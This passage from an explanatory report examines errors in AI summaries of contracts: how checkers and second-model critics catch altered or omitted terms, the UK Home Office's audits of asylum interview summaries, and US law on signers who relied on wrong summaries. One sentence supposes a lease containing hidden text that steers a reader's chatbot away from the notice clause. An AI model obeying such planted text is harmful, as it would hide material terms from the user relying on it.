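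The AI judge was a DeepSeek chat model that marked each pair out of ten. It gave identical sentences 10.00, unrelated ones 1.06 and legally altered ones 6.69, which many people would consider a decent pass. This was largely because the marking scheme deducted one point per error, so turning a duty into an option could lower the mark little more than a minor slip would. The same model's margin was 0.421 with a prompt that closely followed the marking scheme, and 0.687 when Baral gave it a plain instruction without the list of error types. A company that uses an AI judge to approve summaries should probably treat a reversed duty as an automatic failure instead of a deduction.

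The judge also scored opposite edits differently, with an average of 4.72 when a duty became a permission and 8.02 when a permission became a duty. Either edit could harm a tenant. If a lease says the tenant may give notice by email and the summary says the tenant must, the tenant might wrongly rule out giving notice by letter.

Swapping insurer and insured was the hardest common edit to detect, with an average margin of 0.035 across all the checkers Baral tested. That average comes from only 14 pairs, and the similarity measures pull it down, but the result is worrying for contract summaries because much of a contract's meaning depends on who owes what to whom.

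Baral defined each LexFlip edit as changing the law, and no lawyers rated the pairs. The edits follow fixed patterns, some of which resemble the contrasts used to train entailment models, so two-way entailment may have responded more to the pattern than to the legal consequence. The test has no control pairs that differ in wording but not in meaning, so it can't show how many harmless rewordings a checker would reject. Apart from the deleted "not", the edits replace words instead of removing them, so a good margin is evidence that a checker can catch altered terms but little evidence that it can catch omitted ones.

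### What human raters reward

Baral also compared the checkers with human judgments from FrJUDGE, a collection of 297 insurance-form clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. Five law students had rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification kept the legal meaning.

The students' ratings varied widely. Three of them gave an average rating of 7.61, and the other two averaged 4.34. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. If a publisher accepted every simplified clause that scored 6 or more, its decisions would depend heavily on which student it had hired. The correlation between one student's ratings and the average of the other four was 0.597, where 1 means perfect agreement.

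The AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.755 with the average rating. This doesn't mean it is better than a person at legal judgments, since an average is easier to predict than an individual's view. The second-best predictor was the number of words the simplification had lost (0.641), followed by the best similarity measure (0.482) and two-way entailment (0.395).

Word counts matched the students' ratings so well because the students took off a point for each error, the most common error was an omission, and shorter versions tend to omit more. Length is therefore a rough indicator of omissions, but it doesn't show whether the missing words were padding or a ten-day deadline, and a "summary" that copied out the clause would get a perfect score. Word count was also the checker whose scores changed least after the LexFlip edits. A company that chose its checker by agreement with these human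 ratings could end up with one that doesn't detect the difference between a duty and an option.

Baral recommends using such scores to decide which clauses a person should review first, not to certify that a simplified clause is safe to publish.

### Linking each summary to its clause

Another approach is to make checking easier for the reader. *TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2026) describes a reading tool for online terms of service. GPT-4o divides the terms into short passages and summarises each one in at most twelve words. A colour shows whether the passage favours the company or the user, and clicking on a summary opens the original text beside it.

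Because the passages together make up the whole document, the summary shouldn't omit any clause entirely. The café's three-year renewal, for example, would have its own line. Qualifiers within a clause are more likely to be lost. The faithful summary of the indemnity clause earlier needed 33 words, so a twelve-word version would have to leave something out, perhaps the notice deadline, which the reader would then find only by clicking.

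Huang and colleagues tested TermSight on 20 people. Each person spent ten minutes reading Reddit's terms and ten minutes reading those of Poshmark, a clothing marketplace, using TermSight for one and an ordinary page with a table of contents for the other. Nineteen preferred TermSight, and participants found the terms much easier to read and navigate with it. But on average they answered 2.00 out of six comprehension questions correctly with TermSight and 2.15 without it. A study this small could miss a real difference of half a question, but it would have shown an improvement in comprehension as large as the improvement in how people felt about the task.

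Time was part of the problem. The software divided the social media terms into 759 passages and marked 172 of them as relevant to the user. At twelve words each, those 172 summaries would total about 2,000 words, and reading them would take most of the ten minutes before the reader opened any clause. A lease is much shorter, so the tool might work better on one.

Six participants began by comparing the summaries with the original, then relied on the summaries more once they seemed accurate. Early checks are a sensible way to catch a summariser that is often wrong, but they can easily miss rare errors. If one summary in 50 is wrong and errors are independent, someone who checks the first ten has about an 82% chance of finding no errors (0.98¹⁰).

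Readers can find omissions in a summary when they read on into the full text. In an earlier part of the project, three people used summaries that companies had placed at the top of their own policies. After reading further, all three noticed that key details were missing. One found that the company could close an account for no reason, which its summary didn't mention.

### Asking another model

A second model can check the first model's summary, but the errors it catches depend on whether it starts from the summary or the contract. If it starts from the summary, it can require a supporting clause for each statement. This should work well against invented terms, which have no such clause, and fairly well against altered ones.

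Yadav and Gurugubelli, who ran the audit of 510 contracts, had models debate whether a reported clause was really in the contract. The debate cut fabricated detections by 45%. A cut of that size would take Gemini 3 Flash from about five false clauses per contract to about three, which would be useful as long as the debate doesn't also make models miss more real clauses.

A debate about what the first model reported can't reveal a clause that the model never mentioned. The critic may also be too easy to convince, as the reviewing models in Redwood Research's essay sometimes were. It is safer to give the critic the contract and the summary without the first model's explanation of why the summary is good.

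*Better Call CLAUSE* tests whether models can find contradictions and other flaws planted in real contracts. The models often missed subtle flaws and had even more trouble explaining what was legally wrong. The test concerns conflicts within a contract, but a model that overlooks a conflict between two clauses may also overlook one between a clause and a summary. But o3 caught a conflict between two parts of an insurance policy that specialists had missed, so the results probably depend a great deal on the model and on how narrow the question is. Deciding whether a policy covers one deck collapse is much easier than deciding whether anything in a long contract is wrong.

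Looking for contradictions has the same blind spot as debate. A summary that leaves out the renewal clause contradicts nothing.

To catch omissions, the checker has to list the contract's terms before it sees the summary. The GAVEL project built an agent that can do this for lawsuits by searching the case documents and filling in the project's checklist from them. A similar agent could check a lease for terms that usually matter to tenants, such as renewal, notice, deposits and fees, then report any that are in the lease but missing from the summary. A standard list would still miss terms that matter only to a particular tenant, such as a ban on their breed of dog.

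The potential gain is large. If a summariser conveys each of 20 material terms with probability 0.95, only about 36% of its summaries are complete. Suppose a second model independently lists the terms, also with a 5% chance of missing each one, and the software adds whatever the summary lacks. Both models now have to miss a term for it to disappear, and the share of complete summaries rises to

(1 − 0.05 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.95

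Real models' errors won't be independent, because models tend to have trouble with the same rare and complicated clauses. If the second model catches only half of what the first one misses, about 60% of summaries are complete (0.975²⁰). It might help to use a model from another company, or to give the second model a different task from summarizing, such as listing everything that could cost the tenant money.

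### When an institution does the checking

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, is a rare example of an organisation checking AI summaries in live use. Its software writes a short summary of an asylum interview transcript for the official who decides the claim. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 briefing by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, reports that the software uses GPT-4o and that all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026.

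Citing Home Office replies to freedom of information requests, Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the ministry's specialists checked 203 summaries after the launch. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. The other 19 appear in neither total.

The rate could reasonably be put higher or lower. Summaries get a second review if they fail or if a checker flags them for another reason, and 30 of the 56 reviewed again failed the second time. Counting only those 30 gives a rate of about 15%, and counting the 45 and all 19 unexplained cases gives 32%. Even 15% is higher than the rate in the pilot, where specialists removed 9% of summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a written answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

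The two stages defined failure differently. In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information. In the later checks, as Illingworth quotes the rule, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency with the facts. The marking form also has a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A specialist might still call a summary useless because of what it omits, but a summary that leaves out a crucial event could pass if it is accurate and helps readers find their way around the case. The 22% therefore probably understates how many summaries would fail a test of both support and coverage.

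The sample is also tiny. Open Rights Group puts it at 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth reaches a similar figure from the ministry's average caseload of 17,515 a month, and notes that the true number of summaries is undisclosed. If 22% of about 70,000 summaries were bad, there were more than 15,000 bad summaries. The inbox where caseworkers can report them received seven reports in four months. Even if the estimate of 70,000 is ten times too high, caseworkers reported fewer than one bad summary in 200. Many may have noticed errors and worked around them without reporting them, so the reports don't measure how many they caught. An organisation therefore can't infer from receiving few reports that its summaries are accurate.

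Caseworkers are supposed to be the main safeguard. Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). But in the pilot, caseworkers with summaries went through transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than those without, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth takes this to mean that the summary was replacing part of the record, though caseworkers may also have read faster because they already knew the outline of the story. If they were skipping passages, they would have been least likely to find the facts that the summary had left out. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple.

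Asylum seekers are best able to spot an omission because they know what happened and what they said. They can correct the record of their interview, but according to Illingworth they never see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it has used AI. A tenant with an AI negotiating agent can see both the summary and the lease, but doesn't already know what the lease contains.

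## What an approval is worth in law when the summary was wrong

A signature usually binds the signer to the text of the contract, even if the signer relied on a summary that was wrong. Suppose an American tenant signs a lease at $1,200 a month after reading only a summary, which gives the notice period for leaving as thirty days. The lease requires sixty. A year later the tenant gives thirty days' notice and moves out, and the landlord demands another month's rent. The tenant will usually owe it. The exceptions depend largely on who supplied the summary. The rules below are mostly American, and details vary by state.

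### The duty to read

Lawyers call the starting rule the duty to read. The Minnesota Court of Appeals gave a standard version in *The Work Connection, Inc. v. Universal Forest Products, Inc.* (2002). Without fraud or misrepresentation, people who sign a contract can't escape it on the grounds that they didn't read it or thought its terms were different. The tenant didn't read the contract and was mistaken about its terms.

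A misrepresentation is a false statement that leads someone to agree. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential but non-binding account of American case law, even an honest misstatement is enough if it is material. This matters for AI summaries because their errors are usually unintentional. *The Psychology of Misleadingness* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2025) points out that the signer must also have been "justified in relying" on the statement. Businesses can make that hard to show. Amazon's conditions of use, for example, disclaim representations and warranties of any kind.

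A tenant who proves misrepresentation could ask for one of three remedies. Rescission cancels the contract, which would have helped in the first week but does little for someone who has lived in the flat for a year. Reformation rewrites the contract to match what the tenant was told, so the notice period would become thirty days and the tenant would owe nothing more. Damages would leave the lease unchanged and compensate the tenant, perhaps for the $1,200.

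Reformation can also help when two sides negotiate a deal and one of them then writes it up. The Minnesota court cited its own 1984 decision that a party who drafts a contract after an oral agreement and presents it for signature is representing that the contract matches the agreement. If it doesn't, a court can correct the contract. Suppose the landlord's software sent a message agreeing to drop the cleaning fee, but the landlord then sent a lease that still included it. The tenant would have a decent argument for removing the fee, with the messages as evidence.

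### A summary from the other side

The tenant's position is best if the landlord wrote the summary, because the false statement then came from the party trying to enforce the lease. The argument will mostly be about whether the tenant should have checked the lease itself.

The Restatement of Consumer Contracts, which the American Law Institute published in 2024, gives readers more protection on this point. Under section 7, as Wilkinson-Ryan reproduces it, a contract or term that results from a business's deceptive act is unenforceable. An act is deceptive if it has the effect of contradicting, in the standard terms, a material statement the business made before the consumer agreed. Because the test is based on effect, a landlord couldn't defend against the claim by showing that the AI's error was unintentional. If a court adopted section 7 and treated the lease as a consumer contract, the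 sixty-day requirement could be unenforceable.

Section 7 less clearly covers omissions. It also applies to "obscuring the presentation of a material term", but a landlord could reply that leaving the notice period out of a summary doesn't obscure it, since anyone can read it in the lease. The tenant would have to argue that people reasonably expect a summary to mention the notice period.

### The pension summary in *CIGNA v. Amara*

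The leading U.S. case on a wrong summary is the Supreme Court's *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011). CIGNA, an insurer, replaced its pension plan in 1998. The old plan paid retired employees a yearly income based on salary and length of service. The new one gave each employee an account, with an opening sum for the benefits already earned and a contribution each year.

CIGNA told employees that its new plan would "significantly enhance" its retirement programme and that the opening sum represented the full value of what they had earned. In fact, the plan saved the company $10 million a year, and the opening sum left out a valuable right to retire early. Janice Amara had earned a pension of $1,833 a month from age 55, but her opening sum would have bought her $900 a month at that age. The trial court found that CIGNA had misled its employees intentionally.

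ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits, requires a plan's administrator to give members an accurate summary that an average member can understand. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that this requirement makes the summary's terms part of the plan, so that courts could enforce them directly. The Court reasoned that a document informing people of their rights "under the plan" is not itself the plan, and that the law makes the plan's sponsor, not the administrator who writes the summary, responsible for setting the plan's terms.

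The Court's other reason applies to any summary. If every word of a summary were binding, administrators might protect themselves by writing in legal language, and the summary would no longer be simple. Justice Breyer asked readers to imagine how much longer his account of the facts would be if he had feared that anything he left out would lose its legal force.

The Court said the employees might still get relief under another part of ERISA, which allows remedies such as reformation and compensation. They wouldn't always have to prove they had relied on the summary, since some may never have seen it and may have assumed that colleagues would warn them of bad news. But they would have to show actual harm to be compensated. The case went back to the lower courts, and in 2014 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order rewriting the plan. Employees would receive everything they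 had earned under the old plan plus their new contributions, whereas CIGNA's version had given them only the larger of two amounts.

For that remedy, the Second Circuit required clear and convincing evidence that CIGNA had committed fraud or something similar and that the employees were mistaken as a result. It stressed that this was "not a case of mere mistake or error in describing a plan". If CIGNA had used a language model that dropped the early-retirement right, and nobody at the company had noticed, the employees would probably not have won reformation. They might still have claimed compensation, because ERISA required an accurate summary. A landlord who volunteers a summary of a lease usually has no such statutory duty, so *Amara* is a better guide to the legal status of a summary than to what the tenant could recover.

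### The airline chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) does concern an unintentional error by a machine, though it comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within days, and Air Canada refused the application.

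The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a financial loss. The duty came from their commercial relationship as service provider and customer.

The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct policy didn't change the result, because Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

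The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The damages were the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, so in effect Moffatt got the deal the chatbot had described. (The tribunal made two addition errors, and its own figures come to C$670.88.)

The Air Canada decision suggests that a landlord whose own chatbot summarises the lease is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the chatbot. It gives much less guidance on what happens when a contract contradicts the summary. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, but never produced the relevant part, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether those terms would have defeated the claim. In a dispute over a lease, the text would certainly be in evidence. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for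 legal academics, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. A colleague whose message appears in Daly's (2024) email in the same discussion wondered whether the missing terms included an entire agreement clause, which typically provides that only the written contract counts, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer.

### A signing platform's summary

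Docusign and Adobe are not parties to the leases that people sign with their software. In *Amara*, Justice Scalia agreed with the result but not with the discussion of remedies. He objected that reformation deals with fraud by a party to the contract, not with misstatements by a third party, unless the third party was acting as a party's agent. The Second Circuit overcame this objection because CIGNA had both set the plan's terms and controlled the summaries. It left open what would happen if one company set the terms and another controlled the summaries, as is usually the case with a landlord and a platform.

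The tenant could argue that the landlord adopted the platform's summary as its own. This argument seems fairly strong where the landlord reviews an Adobe summary and chooses to share it, and weak where the tenant clicks a button to generate the summary and the landlord never sees it. American contract law sometimes lets people cancel a contract because a third party misled them. But it protects the other party to the contract if that party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the misstatement, and has given something of value or relied materially on the deal. A landlord who has handed over the keys will often qualify for this protection.

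A claim against the platform would look more like Moffatt's, with two added difficulties. The sender usually pays for the service, so the platform could dispute that it owes the signer a duty of care. Platforms can also warn people not to rely on the summary, as Adobe does, whereas the *Moffatt* decision mentions no such warning from the chatbot.

Such a warning probably protects a platform well, though perhaps not completely. Many states have consumer laws modelled on federal policy, under which the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A consumer's lawyer could argue that a company misleads signers when it promotes summaries as a way to understand an agreement but warns in smaller type not to depend on them. A court would presumably consider how prominent each message was.

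### The reader's own chatbot

If the tenant pasted the lease into a chatbot they chose, the landlord has made no false statement. A court can reform a contract only if both sides shared a mistake, or if one side was mistaken and the other committed fraud or similar misconduct. Here only the tenant was mistaken, so the sixty days stand. This seems harsh, but otherwise a landlord's rights would depend on software that the landlord didn't choose and may not know about.

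The tenant's position would be different if the landlord had caused the error. This might happen if, as Arbel warns is possible, a drafter wrote the contract with the reader's AI tool in mind. If a lease contained hidden text that steered chatbots away from the notice clause, a court could plausibly treat the text as obscuring a material term. Otherwise the tenant would have to claim against the chatbot's developer, who could raise the same objections as a platform could about duty, reliance and its terms of service.

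### Approving what an agent agreed

An AI negotiating agent adds a complication, because the law of agency developed around people. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on the subject, states that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. On that view, the software is a tool, so its user made the deal and bears the consequences of an error in its report, as with the chatbot. The textbook predates software that can negotiate a lease, and courts may still apply agency rules to such software. Those rules already cover a tenant whose human agent relied on an AI summary.

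Under agency law, the legal effect of the tenant's approval depends on what the agent was allowed to do beforehand. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) gives an agent actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. The agent has apparent authority if something the principal did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. With either kind, the lease bound the tenant as soon as the agent agreed to it, and the tenant is still bound if the agent later provides a bad summary. If the agent was still waiting for permission, the tenant's click is closer to an ordinary signature, and the duty to read applies.

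Ratification covers the remaining case, in which the agent agreed without authority and the tenant approved later. The law is more protective here. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit quoted the Restatement's rule that a ratification made without knowledge of the material facts doesn't bind the principal, "unless the principal chose to ratify with awareness that such knowledge was lacking". Under Section 4.06, principals take the risk of lacking that knowledge if they had "knowledge of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate further" and ratified without investigating.

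In the Restatement's example, an agent buys a chandelier without authority, and the principal approves the purchase without inspecting it, knowing that it came out of an old building. If the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring, the principal has accepted that risk.

A tenant who approves a thirty-page lease after reading only a half-page summary knows that the summary leaves things out and could read the lease itself. A landlord can therefore argue that the tenant chose to approve the lease without knowing what the summary omitted.

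The argument is weaker for an altered term than for an omitted one. A tenant who reads "thirty days' notice" doesn't sense that anything is missing and has no particular reason to check the lease. The facts of *Kristensen* support this. A marketing company's contractor had sent unlawful text messages, and a recipient argued that the company had ratified them by accepting the resulting sales leads. The company knew that its contractor might use text messages, but the court held that knowing about a commonplace activity was not a red flag. By the same reasoning, knowing generally that AI summaries sometimes contain errors may not be enough to shift the risk to the tenant. A warning beside the approve button, with a link to the lease, would help the landlord.

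*The Work Connection* shows how far a court may go in the principal's favour. A temporary-work agency's timecards had a clause on the back that made the customer responsible for certain injury claims, and the front said that the customer agreed to the terms on the back. The customer's staff signed the cards, and a worker later lost three fingers to a saw. The agency sought $75,207.90 from the customer, arguing among other things that the customer had ratified the clause by accepting the worker's labour. The court rejected this argument because the customer didn't know the clause existed. The decision is unpublished, which limits its use as precedent, and the court also found that the clause was never part of the original oral agreement.

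California's rules, as written, are similarly strict. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a page of notes for jury instructions, quotes a case that requires knowledge of all material facts for both express and implied ratification. Under *Ca. Civ. Code § 2314*, a principal can rescind a ratification made with "imperfect knowledge of the material facts".

DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its reporter, adds in *Ratification* that the principal's consent must identify the act it approves. A tenant who clicks "approve" underneath a summary could therefore say that they approved the deal described there and not the lease. But DeMott also writes that a court may stop the tenant from denying ratification if the tenant appears to have ratified the lease and the landlord reasonably relies on that and suffers a loss, perhaps by turning away other applicants. Because the landlord sees only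 the click, this rule could remove much of the protection that the knowledge requirement offers.

### Would misled people complain?

These exceptions help only people who think they have been wronged and act on it. Wilkinson-Ryan asked 1,501 Americans to each judge one of three fictional purchases. A refrigerator advertised at $499 cost $623, car insurance that promised to "cover everything" excluded glass, and a "no fee" bank account charged $9 a month on balances under $500. Each advertisement had a footnote that either gave some detail of the catch or only mentioned terms and conditions. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

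| Purchase and footnote | Ad is misleading | Consumer is to blame | Consumer should get the deposit back or be able to cancel | State should ban such ads | Consumer agreed to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator, specific | 90.5 | 49.2 | 58.0 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Refrigerator, vague | 89.1 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 87.9 | 38.9 |
| Insurance, specific | 50.0 | 69.8 | 26.0 | 56.3 | 86.6 |
| Insurance, vague | 68.8 | 56.1 | 33.5 | 69.7 | 79.9 |
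| Bank account, specific | 76.7 | 59.2 | 23.5 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| Bank account, vague | 85.1 | 60.7 | 24.9 | 78.6 | 79.0 |

Participants readily called the advertisements misleading and wanted to ban them, but in the insurance and bank cases few would release the customer from the terms. More than half of all participants thought both that the advertisement was misleading and that the customer was to blame. Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people may regard a misleading price as especially unfair, which would explain the sympathy for the refrigerator buyer. If so, people would object more to a summary that misstated the rent than to one that misstated the notice period. But the bank's $9 fee is also a price, and participants had very little sympathy for the bank's customer.

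Wilkinson-Ryan describes an earlier experiment about a phone customer who lost a promotional rate after a late payment, under a clause deep in the contract. The customer hadn't read or expected the clause, but 74% of participants thought the customer had consented to it, and 17% thought not.

*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, covers something closer to a false summary. In four studies, lay people judged cases in which a seller lied about a product or service and the customer signed a contract that contradicted the lie without reading it. Legally trained respondents recognised that the deception mattered, but lay respondents believed that the customer had consented and that the contract would be enforced as written. The lie made little difference to their answers. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also report that the fine print made people less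 inclined to sue, complain or warn others about the company. Telling them about consumer protection law changed some of their views but didn't fully remove the effect.

The participants in these studies were judging other people's contracts, and someone facing a $1,200 bill might be less forgiving. None of the summaries or advertisements were AI-generated. Still, a tenant whose landlord supplied the wrong notice period could easily have a good claim and pay anyway because they believe the lease settles the matter. That belief is much closer to the truth for a tenant who relied on their own chatbot.
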